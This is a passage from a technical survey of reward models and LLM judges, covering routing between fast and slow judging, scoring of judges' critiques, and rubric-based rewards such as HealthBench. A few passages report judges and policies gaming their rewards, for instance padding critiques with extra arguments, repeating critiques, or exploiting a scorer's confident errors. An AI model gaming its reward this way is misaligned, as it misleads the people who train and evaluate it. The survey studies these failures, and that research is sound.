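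- Intuition confidence is the gap between the two verdicts' probabilities, |p(A) − p(B)|. The threshold for the 8-billion-parameter model is 0.642, so the example above, with a gap of 0.5, fails.
- Token confidence is the average of −log p over the 20 most probable tokens other than "A" and "B". It falls when probability leaks to irrelevant tokens. The threshold is about 15.1, which corresponds to a typical probability of less than one in three million.

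Each threshold is the average value for training pairs that fast mode got right. The paper's formula starts slow mode only when both tests fail, but in the experiments the model probably used slow mode when either test failed. On RewardBench, using both tests saved 39.1% of the tokens, while using only one saved 57.7% or 42.9%, depending on the test. If slow mode had required both tests to fail, using both would have saved more tokens than using either alone.

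These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model. The savings compare the combined system with slow mode:

| Benchmark | Fast | Slow | Combined | Tokens saved | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 87.5 | 91.9 | 92.0 | 39.1% | 44.0% |
| RM-Bench | 80.3 | 88.2 | 87.9 | 22.3% | 35.2% |
| JudgeBench | 65.1 | 72.4 | 73.0 | 6.2% | 9.5% |
| Average | 77.6 | 84.2 | 84.3 | 22.5% | 27.1% |

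The combined system is as accurate as slow mode and uses 22.5% fewer tokens. This saving is modest given that a fast verdict takes about 0.12 seconds and a slow one about 27. On JudgeBench, fast mode decides less than a tenth of the comparisons, so the combined system saves almost no tokens there. The Skywork V2 scalar model with a Qwen3 backbone of the same size averages 83.2 in the paper's comparison without generating any text, although it needed far more training data.

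A router that always picked the right mode would score 90.3% on JudgeBench, which Wu and colleagues take as a sign that better routing could add a lot. But much of that score comes from having two attempts at a question with two possible answers, since at least one of two coin flips would give the right verdict 75% of the time.

*CAMEL* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and a single test, the gap between the log-probabilities of the two verdicts. The model reconsiders if the gap is below 5, so it accepts a first verdict only at odds of about 148 to 1 or higher. On the same three benchmarks, it averages 76.8% if it never reconsiders, 81.1% with the test and 82.9% if it always reconsiders, so using the test loses almost a third of the gain from always reconsidering. To keep the model from repeating its first verdict, the researchers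 trained it on each pair twice, once with "A" and once with "B" filled in as the first verdict. They call this step crucial, but a version trained without it still averages 82.7% when it always reconsiders.

### Accuracy by difficulty

RM-Bench, where elaborate style favours the correct response in easy pairs and the wrong one in hard pairs, shows which errors routing fixes:

| Scorer | Easy | Normal | Hard |
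|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, preference model only | 87.2 | 72.0 | 44.9 |
| Xu and colleagues, 44.1% of pairs sent | 93.6 | 86.9 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on every pair | 94.0 | 91.3 | 78.9 |
| Fast-Slow, fast mode | 79.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 |
| Fast-Slow, slow mode | 89.5 | 87.8 | 87.4 |
| Fast-Slow, combined | 89.0 | 87.7 | 87.0 |

When a scalar model scores high on easy pairs and low on hard ones, this is mainly a sign that it is biased toward elaborate responses. A scorer that always picked the more elaborate response would get every easy pair right and every hard pair wrong. Wu and colleagues motivate their design by observing that scalar models do better on easy pairs and judges on hard ones, as if each had its own strength. Their own fast mode doesn't show this pattern, even though it doesn't reason.

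Routing helped Xu and colleagues' model least on hard pairs, where the model most needed help. With 44.1% of pairs sent to the judge, it closed 94% of the gap to DeepSeek-R1 on easy pairs, 77% on normal pairs and 60% on hard pairs. This is probably because an elaborate wrong answer looks much like the responses that won in the training data, so its estimated distance from that data stays low.

### Confident errors

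Neither method passes a comparison to the judge when the fast scorer is confident but wrong. Xu and colleagues' method misses an error if the comparison resembles the training data, and the Fast-Slow model misses one if nearly all the probability is on the wrong verdict.

On benchmarks, the Fast-Slow model makes few such errors. It accepted 5,687 of 14,632 fast verdicts, and 214 of these were wrong. Slow mode would have corrected 64 of those 214. The tests caught the other 1,459 of the 1,523 errors that slow mode could fix, or 95.8%.

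A scalar model did much worse in one of Li and colleagues' tests. They accepted the Skywork V2 model's choice if its two scores differed by at least 4 and sent the other pairs to GPT-6. This was 2.84 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone on RewardBench but 6.67 points less accurate on JudgeBench. The scalar model decided about 91 of the 270 JudgeBench pairs, and the combination got 18 fewer right than GPT-6 did, so at least about a fifth of those choices must have been wrong.

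The researchers chose that threshold on a small sample, two thirds of it from RewardBench. They recommend choosing a threshold for each kind of task on about 100 labelled pairs, and accepting it only if a pessimistic estimate of the lost accuracy stays within two points. With JEV as the fast scorer, this rule matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly on 570 new pairs, but it sent 74% of them to GPT-6 and so saved only a quarter of the fee. In policy training, a threshold chosen at the start may stop being safe as the policy's responses change.

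Even a router that detected every confident error would help only if the judge didn't make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, collected the 84 most confident errors that JEV made when rating essays, dialogues and answers on scales. Three language-model judges gave the same wrong rating as JEV in 96% of their verdicts, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent. Combining JEV with a judge mainly saved money. Even with thresholds picked in hindsight, the combination beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

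On JudgeBench, by contrast, GPT-6 corrected 60 of JEV's 75 errors. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A stronger model can work out the answers to JudgeBench problems, but the correct rating of an essay depends on conventions that the human raters followed and none of the judges had read. Passing a comparison to a judge may therefore help less for open-ended writing than it did on JudgeBench.

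Confident errors should matter more in training than on a benchmark, because the policy can learn to exploit them. If the resulting text is strange, the distance estimate should rise and the router should call the judge. If the policy only makes its answers a little longer or more cautious, they will still look familiar, and the router won't call the judge. None of these studies measured how many confident errors a router misses as the policy changes. Developers could measure this by also sending the judge a small random sample of the comparisons that the scalar model is confident about. In Xu and colleagues' setup, a sample of 2% of the comparisons would add about 30 calls per batch.

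## Can the critique be scored as well as the verdict?

A judge trained on verdicts alone can reach the right verdict for bad reasons, so some developers also reward the critique. A second model usually grades the critique, and the judge can learn that model's errors.

### How often right verdicts have bad reasons

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a judge's correct verdict comes with a flawed critique. It used HelpSteer3, where annotators explained their preferences in writing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human one. The critique was flawed in 26% of correct verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% from Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1. On mathematics problems, models almost never reached the right answer through invalid reasoning, because the answers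 to these problems are hard to guess.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a rate of only 12% for Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same dataset. The checker was Gemini 3 Pro, which first merged the annotators' comments into a reference critique. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest rate of all the judges, 5.6%, but its critiques were compared with references it had written itself. The measured rate therefore depends a good deal on how the checking is done.

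Comparing judges under the same checker is more informative. RRM (a 32-billion-parameter judge) and an untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had almost the same verdict accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7% and 74.1%), but 59% of RRM's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40% of Qwen3's. When Lai and colleagues trained a policy with each judge, the reward rose in both runs, but the policy trained with Qwen3 kept improving while the one trained with RRM got worse.

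Across all the judges they tested this way, the share of pairs with both a right verdict and a sound reason correlated at 0.95 with the quality of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for verdict accuracy alone. One judge, RRM, probably accounts for much of that difference. For the other six, the published scores give correlations of about 0.90 for the combined measure and 0.81 for verdict accuracy, so verdict accuracy was a decent guide as well.

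In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how many of the annotators' reasons a judge finds. The best of 19 models found only about 40%. Missing the rest doesn't necessarily mean a model reasoned badly, since each model could list only five reasons and annotators may mention points that didn't decide their verdict.

One case shows the difference between a good reason and a bad one. A user wanted ads of at most 100 characters for a product called Tips. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both picked the response that the annotators preferred. The o3 model cited the other response's failure to stay within the limit or name the product. The o3-mini model cited the preferred response's emoji and the label "Under 100 Characters" on its ads as strengths, without checking their length.

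### RM-NLHF: comparing the critique with a human one

The simplest way to score a critique would be to ask a language model whether it is sound. RM-NLHF tested this on a small sample of 49 critiques that the researchers had labelled by hand. GPT-5 mini agreed with their labels 49% of the time when it assessed the critique directly, and 86% of the time when it compared the critique's main arguments with those in a human critique.

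Their method, RM-NLHF, uses this comparison during training:

1. GPT-5 mini counts the decisive arguments in the human critique. If the human found a fatal error, such as a false central claim, only that error counts.
2. It counts the decisive arguments in the judge's critique.
3. It counts the matches. Two arguments match only if they make the same point about the same response, and each argument can match only once.
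4. Precision P is the share of the judge's arguments that match, and recall R is the share of the human's arguments that match. The similarity S is their F1 score, 2PR / (P + R).

The judge's reward is then

- −1 if the output has no readable verdict
- 0 if the verdict is wrong
- 1 if the verdict is right and S is at most 0.5
- 1 + λ if the verdict is right and S is above 0.5

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Wrong verdicts earn no bonus because their critiques are almost always flawed.

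Suppose an annotator wrote that response B gives a false cause for the blue sky, and λ is 1. The four critiques from the earlier example would be scored like this:

| Critique | Verdict | Reward | Advantage | Advantage without the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B gives a false cause | A | 2 | 1.34 | 0.90 |
| A is longer, so it is better | A | 1 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| B is warmer and suits a child | B | 0 | −0.45 | −0.30 |
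| Discusses both and never decides | none | −1 | −1.34 | −1.51 |

Training still reinforces the critique about length, but only half as strongly as before. It would discourage that critique if all four verdicts were right and only one of the other critiques earned the bonus. The rewards would then be 2, 1, 1 and 1, giving an advantage of 1.73 to the critique with the bonus and −0.58 to each of the others.

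Like RightDiff, R-Align and *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* multiply the verdict and critique parts of the reward instead of adding them. With multiplication, a hard pair gives no training signal if none of the sampled critiques is good enough, whereas with addition the judge can still learn from the verdict. None of these papers compares the two rules directly. But in R-Align, training a 14-billion-parameter judge on verdicts alone raised the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons from 40% to 47%, while requiring both parts lowered it to 29%.

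The judge also learned to exploit the comparison. When the researchers measured similarity by recall, the judge listed more and more arguments until some matched. F1 discourages this by penalizing unmatched arguments. A critique that finds B's false cause but adds two other decisive arguments has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so S is exactly 0.5 and the critique gets no bonus, even if the additions are true. In longer runs with F1, the judge began repeating the same critique, so GPT-5 mini now gives repetitive critiques a similarity of zero.

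### MetaRM: scoring without a human critique

Only 36,000 of the 164,000 preference pairs in the main experiment had human critiques. In a smaller test, rewarding the verdict on every pair and adding a bonus for the critique where a human critique was available worked worse than rewarding the verdict alone.

The researchers therefore trained a scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward on the other pairs. It starts as a copy of the judge's base model with a reward head. It reads the prompt, both responses and the critique, and learns by regression on the rewards from pairs with human critiques. On a pair without one, a right verdict earns

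reward = 1 + max(0, MetaRM's prediction − 1)

A prediction of 1.6 adds a bonus of 0.6, while a prediction of 0.7 adds nothing. Whether the verdict is right still depends on the label.

A frozen MetaRM becomes less accurate as the judge's critiques change, so the researchers update it at every training step. They train it on the judge's new critiques of pairs that also have human critiques, then use it to score the critiques of the other pairs. The whole method lengthens a training step by 26% for a 7-billion-parameter judge and 17% for a 32-billion-parameter one.

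Scoring the critique as well as the verdict raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy on seven benchmarks from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper reports 64.8%, but the seven scores it lists average 63.4%.) The effect was clearer in policies trained with the two judges. Four language models compared these policies' responses on Arena-Hard v2. The policy trained with the judge that had both rewards won 52% of comparisons on average and lost 39%, and it came out ahead with all four models. Its responses were also shorter, so length doesn't explain the result.

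MetaRM is less reliable without the label. When its prediction was the entire reward on pairs without human critiques, an 8-billion-parameter Llama judge scored 35.6% on RewardBench 2, compared with 52.0% when the reward depended first on the label. A Qwen judge scored about the same either way.

### DeepSeek-GRM: choosing which critiques vote

A scalar model can also screen critiques after the judge is trained. The judge in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, is DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses and scores each from 1 to 10. It does this many times, and a plain vote sums each response's scores.

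A scalar "meta reward model" can rate the critiques themselves, so that only the scores from the better half are counted. Suppose four critiques give response A scores of 7, 6, 4 and 5, and response B scores of 5, 5, 9 and 6. B wins by 25 to 22 when all four critiques are counted. If the meta reward model rates the first two critiques highest, A wins by 13 to 10.

These are average scores on four benchmarks, where a single critique scores 67.9:

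| Critiques sampled | All critiques vote | Better half votes |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Screening eight critiques worked better than a plain vote among 32, and it takes far less compute. But with eight critiques, screening lowered accuracy on RMB, a benchmark of varied real-world tasks, from 69.5% to 68.8%. Liu and colleagues did not train a policy with this system and left that to future work.

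The meta reward model has the same weakness as ReflectRM's comparisons of critiques, because its training label is only whether the critique's scores rank the correct response first. Screening critiques this way can make verdicts more accurate, but it does not directly screen out bad reasons.

### Dual RM: following the judge's advice

If a critique identifies what is wrong with a response, fixing that problem should improve the response. *DUAL RM* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this idea to test critiques. The judge picks a criterion, compares two responses on it and gives a verdict with comments. It then revises each response based on its comments, and a scalar model scores both responses before and after the revision.

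Let s₁ and s₂ be the original scores and ŝ₁ and ŝ₂ the scores after revision. If the judge preferred response 1, the critique's score is

- ŝ₂ − s₂ if ŝ₁ > ŝ₂
- ŝ₁ − ŝ₂ if ŝ₁ < ŝ₂

The critique's score is the amount by which the losing response improves, provided that the winner stays ahead. If the loser overtakes the winner, the score is negative.

Suppose response A originally scores 1.2 and response B scores 0.4. The judge prefers A and comments that B gives a false cause. If the revised responses score 1.3 and 1.1, the critique scores 0.7, the increase in B's score. If the judge had only complained that B was too short, a longer B might have scored 0.6, and the critique would have scored 0.2.

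The rule can penalize a critique that found exactly what was wrong, though. B was warmer and livelier than A, so it may well be the better answer once its false cause is removed. If the revised B scores 1.5 and the revised A 1.3, the critique earns −0.2.

In GRPO training, the researchers rescale these scores to run from 0 to 1 within each group, then add 1 if the verdict matches the label. A wrong verdict with the group's highest-scoring critique therefore gets the same reward as a right verdict with the lowest-scoring one. RM-NLHF gives no credit for critiques with wrong verdicts, and its average fell from 63.4% to 62.8% without that rule.

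Liang and colleagues describe a Matryoshka doll problem, in which every checker needs another checker. They present Dual RM as an escape, but the chain ends because they decide to trust the scalar model, which learned from preference data. The GRPO reward also still needs labels.

An 8-billion-parameter judge scored 83.6% on RewardBench after fine-tuning and 88.4% after GRPO. The paper doesn't include the same judge trained on verdicts alone, so it is unclear how much the revision test contributed.

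### STEP-GRM: checking one criterion at a time

*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* introduces STEP-GRM, a judge that writes a list of criteria, gives a verdict of A, B or tie on each, and then picks a winner. Training only on the final verdict leaves the first two stages unsupervised, so the judge can pick a winner first and then write criteria and verdicts to match. STEP-GRM is also trained with a separate signal for each of those two stages.

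The training signal for choosing criteria comes from a reference rubric that the judge is given only during training. The judge first writes an evaluation without the rubric. The same model then computes the probability of each token in that evaluation with the rubric in its input. An additional loss gives more weight to the tokens that the rubric makes more probable.

For the verdicts on single criteria, the signal comes from a 4-billion-parameter model called the probe. The probe reads the prompt, both responses and one criterion, but not the judge's final verdict, so it can't adjust its answer to fit. Its weights stay fixed. The reward is

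reward = (1 if the final verdict is right) + (share of criteria on which judge and probe agree) + 0.2 × format reward

Suppose the judge compares the blue-sky responses on accuracy, vocabulary and warmth, writes A for all three, and picks A. If the probe's answers are A, tie and B, the judge matches the probe on one criterion in three, and with correct formatting its reward is 1.53. If the judge instead writes A, tie and B but still picks A, its reward is 2.2.

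The researchers tested the stages on HelpSteer3, using another Qwen model to compare the judge's work with the annotators' reasons:

| Training | Final verdict right | Criteria match the annotators' | Single-criterion verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 72.8 | 30.2 | 58.6 |
| Plus reward for the verdict alone | 74.9 | 27.4 | 54.3 |
| Plus STEP-GRM's signals | 76.7 | 35.3 | 65.8 |
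| STEP-GRM without the probe | 75.6 | 32.5 | 56.5 |
| STEP-GRM without the reference rubric | 76.2 | 28.8 | 63.4 |

Verdict-only training improved the final choice but made both earlier stages worse. Each added signal mainly helped the stage it was meant for, which is good evidence that the stages need separate supervision. The effect on benchmark accuracy was smaller. For the 4-billion-parameter judge, the average of RewardBench and RM-Bench rose from 78.3% with verdict-only training to 79.7% with the added signals.

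Training the probe for this narrow task helped more than using a larger model. Replacing the probe with a 32-billion-parameter model that lacked this training lowered the average to 78.9%, and a trained 8-billion-parameter probe did no better than the 4-billion-parameter one.

### What the checkers assume

Each method works only if its checker is right about something that the method doesn't test:

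| Checker | What it learned from | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| MetaRM | Similarity to HelpSteer3 annotators' critiques | The annotators' reasons were the right ones, and similar reasons matter in other data |
| DeepSeek-GRM's meta reward model | Whether each critique picked the labelled response | A right verdict is a sign of a good critique |
| Dual RM's scalar model | Preference pairs | A revision that raises the score also improves the response |
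| STEP-GRM's probe | A larger Qwen model's verdicts on single criteria | That model judged each criterion separately |

The last assumption is doubtful. The larger model wrote its criteria, single verdicts and final choice in one evaluation, and the researchers kept the evaluations whose final choice was right. If that model also adjusted its single verdicts to fit its final choice, the probe learned from the same fault it is supposed to correct.

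Dual RM is vulnerable to a scalar model that overrates some feature of the text. If the model overrates headings, a comment such as "this needs more structure" will produce a revision with a higher score, and training will reinforce that kind of comment. The labels limit the damage but can't remove it, since a judge can reach the right verdict by chance. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a weak scalar model may give unreliable supervision, but they didn't train judges with different scalar models to measure this.

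DeepSeek-GRM's results offer indirect evidence that a scalar model's strengths and weaknesses carry over. Liu and colleagues varied how many of 32 critiques could vote, and they also trained an ordinary scalar reward model from the same Gemma 2 base as the judge and the meta reward model. PPE Correctness tests for objectively right answers:

| Scorer | PPE Correctness | RMB |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 critiques vote | 60.4 | 69.7 |
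| Best 16 vote | 63.2 | 70.3 |
| Best 8 vote | 64.7 | 69.1 |
| Best critique decides | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| Ordinary scalar model | 66.7 | 57.9 |

As the meta reward model gets more influence over the verdict, the results move closer to the ordinary scalar model's, which raises scores on PPE Correctness and lowers them on RMB. This is probably because the meta reward model itself favors one of the responses and scores critiques higher when they favor the same one. Counting the votes of only half of the critiques kept most of the improvement without the loss on RMB.

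Dual RM shows a weaker version of the same effect when a scalar model chooses among ten criteria at scoring time. The researchers tried five scalar models with the same trained judge. The weakest was right on only 59% of RewardBench's harder chat prompts, and its choices lowered the judge's accuracy on them from 82.0% to 80.9%. A stronger model, which was right on 87% of those prompts, raised the judge's accuracy to 84.0%. But the weakest model's choices still helped slightly on safety prompts, where it was right only 62% of the time.

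The five scalar models raised the judge's overall RewardBench score from 88.4% to between 89.5% and 91.1%. The best of them scored 96.4% by itself, so a developer who needed only the ranking would have done better to use that model without the judge.

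## How does a human-written rubric shape the critique and the score?

The HelpSteer3 annotators explained their preferences after reading the responses. A rubric writer specifies beforehand what a good response needs, so a judge can apply the same standard to responses that no person has read. The writer's influence then depends on how the judge interprets each criterion and on the rule that turns the judge's marks into a reward.

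### HealthBench and its points

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to test how well models answer health questions. Each of its 5,000 conversations, mostly written by models, ends with a message for the tested model to answer. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for these conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. TechRound reports that a criterion is worth up to 10 points or carries a penalty.

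Suppose a parent asks how to bring down a toddler's fever, and a physician writes this rubric:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Lists the warning signs that need urgent care | 5 |
| Asks the child's exact age | 3 |
| Suggests giving plenty of fluids | 2 |
| Recommends aspirin, which can be dangerous for children | −4 |

A language model acts as the grader and decides whether the response meets each criterion. The score is then

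score = (points for all criteria met, including penalties) / (sum of the positive points)

A response that lists the warning signs and suggests fluids, but also recommends aspirin, scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 0.3. Dividing by the total positive points available puts rubrics of different lengths on one scale, with a maximum of 1.

Scores have no such lower limit. A response that only recommends aspirin scores −0.4, which is worse than an empty response. *InclusionMed* (2026) explains that HealthBench Professional, a newer benchmark built from clinicians' questions, raises a negative result to zero only after averaging over all responses. The original benchmark probably works the same way. OpenAI reported a score of exactly 0.0 for GPT-4o on the HealthBench Hard subset, and an average of many scores would almost never be exactly zero if none of them could be negative.

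### Does the grader agree with physicians?

OpenAI used GPT-4.1 as its grader. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*, the model agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other.

*MeditronFO* (2026) repeated the test with another grader, Gemma-4-31B, on 29,511 decisions about whether a response met a criterion. Two to five physicians had labelled each one. The paper measured agreement by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A grader that always answers "met" gets at most 0.5. Gemma scored 0.698 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.672 against each other. Physicians evidently read the same criterion differently quite often, so their agreement with each other is a modest standard for a grader to match.

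Gemma nevertheless graded more leniently than GPT-4.1. It gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b a higher HealthBench score at low reasoning effort than OpenAI had published for the same model at high effort. The MeditronFO researchers found that Gemma was lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. The test against physicians covered only "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations, so a grader can pass it and still be too lenient on the rest.

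Narrower criteria may be easier to grade consistently. *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models* (Ismail, Chen and Merali, 2026) used five clinical scenarios with 25 to 62 criteria each. Each criterion checked one thing and was meant not to overlap with the others. Three language-model graders matched the expert's labels on 92.8% to 94.6% of 552 decisions. But the tested models met only about 40% of the criteria, so a grader that always answered "not met" would have matched about 60% of the labels. These figures measure plain agreement rather than macro F1, so they aren't comparable with Gemma's.

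### Where scores stand

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these scores on a scale of 0 to 100, adjusted for length:

| Model | HealthBench | HealthBench Hard | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.5 | 31.5 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0 | 33.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 36.6 | 64.7 |

Scores on the original HealthBench have almost stopped changing. Without the length adjustment, GPT-6 Astra scores 56.9, while o3 scored 59.8 in 2025. OpenAI believes HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, where the remaining differences between models mostly reflect inconsistent grading. The *InclusionMed* team dropped HealthBench from its index because the scores of eight current models, large and small, had a standard deviation of at most 4 points.

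The length adjustment offsets the advantage that adding up points gives to longer answers. A longer answer has more chances to meet a positive criterion, and most padding loses no points. On HealthBench Professional, OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. GPT-6 Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so the deduction lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7. Training a policy on rubric totals also rewards longer answers, unless the developer adds a similar deduction to the reward.

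A single total score also hides where a model is weak. Across the ten highest-ranked models in InclusionMed's index, the median HealthBench Professional score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 48.8 for safety and ethics, and 47.0 for medical calculations. The safety and ethics scores ranged from 21.0 to 62.5.

### Where the rubric enters

The easiest approach for a developer is to put the whole rubric in the judge's prompt and ask for one overall score. The weight of each criterion then depends on the judge. In the fever example, the judge could give the response that recommends aspirin a 2 out of 10 or a 6, because it doesn't have to apply the physician's −4 for aspirin exactly.

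A program can instead prompt the judge with one criterion at a time. Each critique then addresses a narrow question, such as whether the response recommends aspirin, so the judge can't skip an awkward criterion or decide it based on a good overall impression. A developer can also see which criteria a response failed. However, with 16 responses per prompt and an average of 7.5 criteria per rubric, this method takes 120 judgments per prompt instead of 16.

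Rubrics can also be part of a judge's training data. Prometheus, a judge from 2023 with a successor in 2024, learned to take an instruction, a response, a reference answer and whatever rubric it was given, then write feedback and a score. General-purpose models can now do much of this without special training. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on more than a million examples of grading by one criterion. On Feedback Bench, Prometheus's benchmark, this training raised the correlation between the model's scores and the reference scores only from 0.752 to 0.756.

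On the researchers' own test data, where GPT-5 supplied the reference scores, the same training raised the correlation with those scores from 0.636 to 0.952. The untrained model had the same criteria in its prompt, so the judge seems to have learned mostly how GPT-5 grades, and much less about applying unfamiliar rubrics.

### Rubrics as Rewards

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a policy. For each of about 20,000 medical prompts, GPT-4o wrote a rubric from a reference answer and labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote 16 responses to each prompt. GPT-4o mini judged the responses, and the policy learned from them through GRPO.

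The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. For the explicit total, the judge decides on each criterion separately, and

reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) / (sum of all the weights)

with weights of 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls avoided. For the overall mark, which the paper calls implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a mark from 1 to 10, which a program rescales to run from 0 to 1.

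The overall mark worked best. Compared with a judge that gave a mark from 1 to 10 without a rubric, it produced relative gains in the policy's scores of up to 31% on HealthBench and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam. (In the July 2025 version, Gunjal and colleagues gave 28% for a subset of HealthBench.) They suggest that fixed weights are brittle. However, they instruct the judge to begin with the mark, so this rubric affects the score without the judge first writing a critique.

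A second experiment used the physicians' own rubrics. The researchers trained policies on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others:

| What the judge sees besides the prompt and response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9 |
| Reference answer | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric, made without a reference answer | 32.0 |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8 |
| Model-written rubric, made from a reference answer | 35.9 |

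The physicians' rubrics added 10.9 points, but showing the judge a good answer added 7.8. Much of a rubric's value here may therefore come from the medical facts it gives a weak judge, and less from dividing the assessment into criteria. The paper calls even its weakest rubric method significantly better than using a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points.

The gap between the physicians' rubrics and the best model-written ones is probably due to chance, because a run that appears to repeat the 35.9 setup in another of the paper's experiments scored 37.2. In that experiment, removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8, removing the pitfalls left it at 37.2, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9. So a varied list of criteria seems to matter more than the exact weights. In all these tests, the policies trained on the same kind of criteria that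 the benchmark uses, and GPT-4o mini both supplied the rewards and graded the results.

Gunjal and colleagues point out that an automatic check of a final answer is a rubric with one criterion. Rubrics can supplement such checks or replace them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes a method for mathematics that penalizes invalid steps even when the final answer is right.

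### When good marks offset a dangerous one

A sum allows strengths to make up for a serious failing. The table shows what GRPO would do with four responses to the fever question, first with the ordinary total and then with a hard constraint that sets the reward to zero for any response that recommends aspirin:

| Response | Total | Advantage | Reward with hard constraint | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
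| Meets all three positive criteria | 1.0 | 1.57 | 1.0 | 1.65 |
| Meets all three, but recommends aspirin | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Gives warning signs and fluids, but recommends aspirin | 0.3 | −0.87 | 0 | −0.80 |
| Only asks the child's age | 0.3 | −0.87 | 0.3 | −0.06 |

With the ordinary total, training reinforces a response that recommends aspirin for a toddler, because the rest of the response is better than average. The ordinary total also treats a harmless but thin response the same as a dangerous one. The hard constraint fixes both problems, but it no longer distinguishes between the two responses that recommend aspirin.

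Larger penalties help only if they are large relative to the rubric's full range of scores. *WHBench* (2026), a benchmark on women's health, gives 6 points for passing a safety criterion and takes away 5 for failing it. According to the paper, this ensures that a well-formatted but dangerous response can't score well. But raw scores run from −58 to 92, and the benchmark rescales them with (raw + 58) / 150. A response that failed only this criterion would lose 11 points out of 150 and still score 93%. The rescaling doesn't change GRPO's advantages.

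A stricter rule requires a response to meet every criterion. PhysicianBench, which *InclusionMed* includes in its index, has agents work through 100 cases in simulated health records and counts a case as passed only if the agent passes every checkpoint. GPT-6 Astra passed about 87% of the 670 checkpoints but only 46% of the cases. All-or-nothing scoring is a reasonable test of whether someone could rely on the work, but as a reward it would often be too sparse, since GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every response misses a checkpoint. *ClinConsensus* uses a threshold to keep strengths in one area from offsetting failures in another.

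### One rubric for every task, or one for each

Physicians wrote HealthBench's criteria for particular conversations. Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics written for each prompt worked better than one general rubric with criteria such as "contains correct information" and "is concise", though a general rubric could save developers most of the work of writing criteria.

Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ActReview*, made a similar comparison with an 8-billion-parameter policy that reviews scientific papers. It first finds weaknesses, then suggests revisions. After fine-tuning on examples, the policy trained with GRPO on one of three rewards:

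| Training | Weaknesses found | Suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| Plus one fixed rubric per task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| Plus a judge's direct score, no rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| Plus a rubric for each weakness in each paper | 69.3 | 73.4 |

The fixed rubric was worse than no rubric. A general criterion can't specify which experiment is missing from a particular paper, and a competent but generic review may meet most of the criteria. If so, the responses in a group would get similar rewards, even when a judge without a rubric could tell them apart.

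GPT-5.4 wrote the specific rubrics, which use hard constraints and weighted criteria. It worked from a person's reference review, a reference of its own and a varied sample of the policy's earlier attempts, which show the policy's mistakes so that GPT-5.4 can name them in the rubric. GPT-5.4 also did most of the scoring during training and graded the policies in the table. People compared the final policy with other systems but didn't compare the four training methods. Their results were close to GPT-5.4's. On suggestions, for example, people preferred the final policy to GPT-5.1 56.8% of the time, and GPT-5.4 as judge preferred it 51.9% of the time.

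In CriticGen, Du and colleagues go further and write a separate rubric for each answer. Raters compared these rubrics with a fixed list of nine criteria on 240 answers. On a five-point scale, the answer-specific rubrics scored higher for relevance (3.97 against 3.33) and for covering the answer's likely failings (4.24 against 4.03). The fixed list already covered most kinds of mistake but included criteria that had little to do with the answer.

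Rubrics that differ from one response to the next suit revision better than ranking, because responses are easier to compare on shared criteria, as in CE-RM. CriticGen uses its criteria to improve a single answer. For each criterion, the model writes a score, a reason, a suggested change and a revised answer. In a test with a 4-billion-parameter model, GPT-5 judged 73.5% of the revisions better than the originals. Leaving the reasons out of training lowered that share to 60.5%.

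Without the reasons, the scores' correlation with GPT-5's fell only slightly, from 0.941 to 0.932. This is unsurprising because the model writes the score before the reason, so the reason can guide the revision but not the score.

### Ambiguous, overlapping and missing criteria

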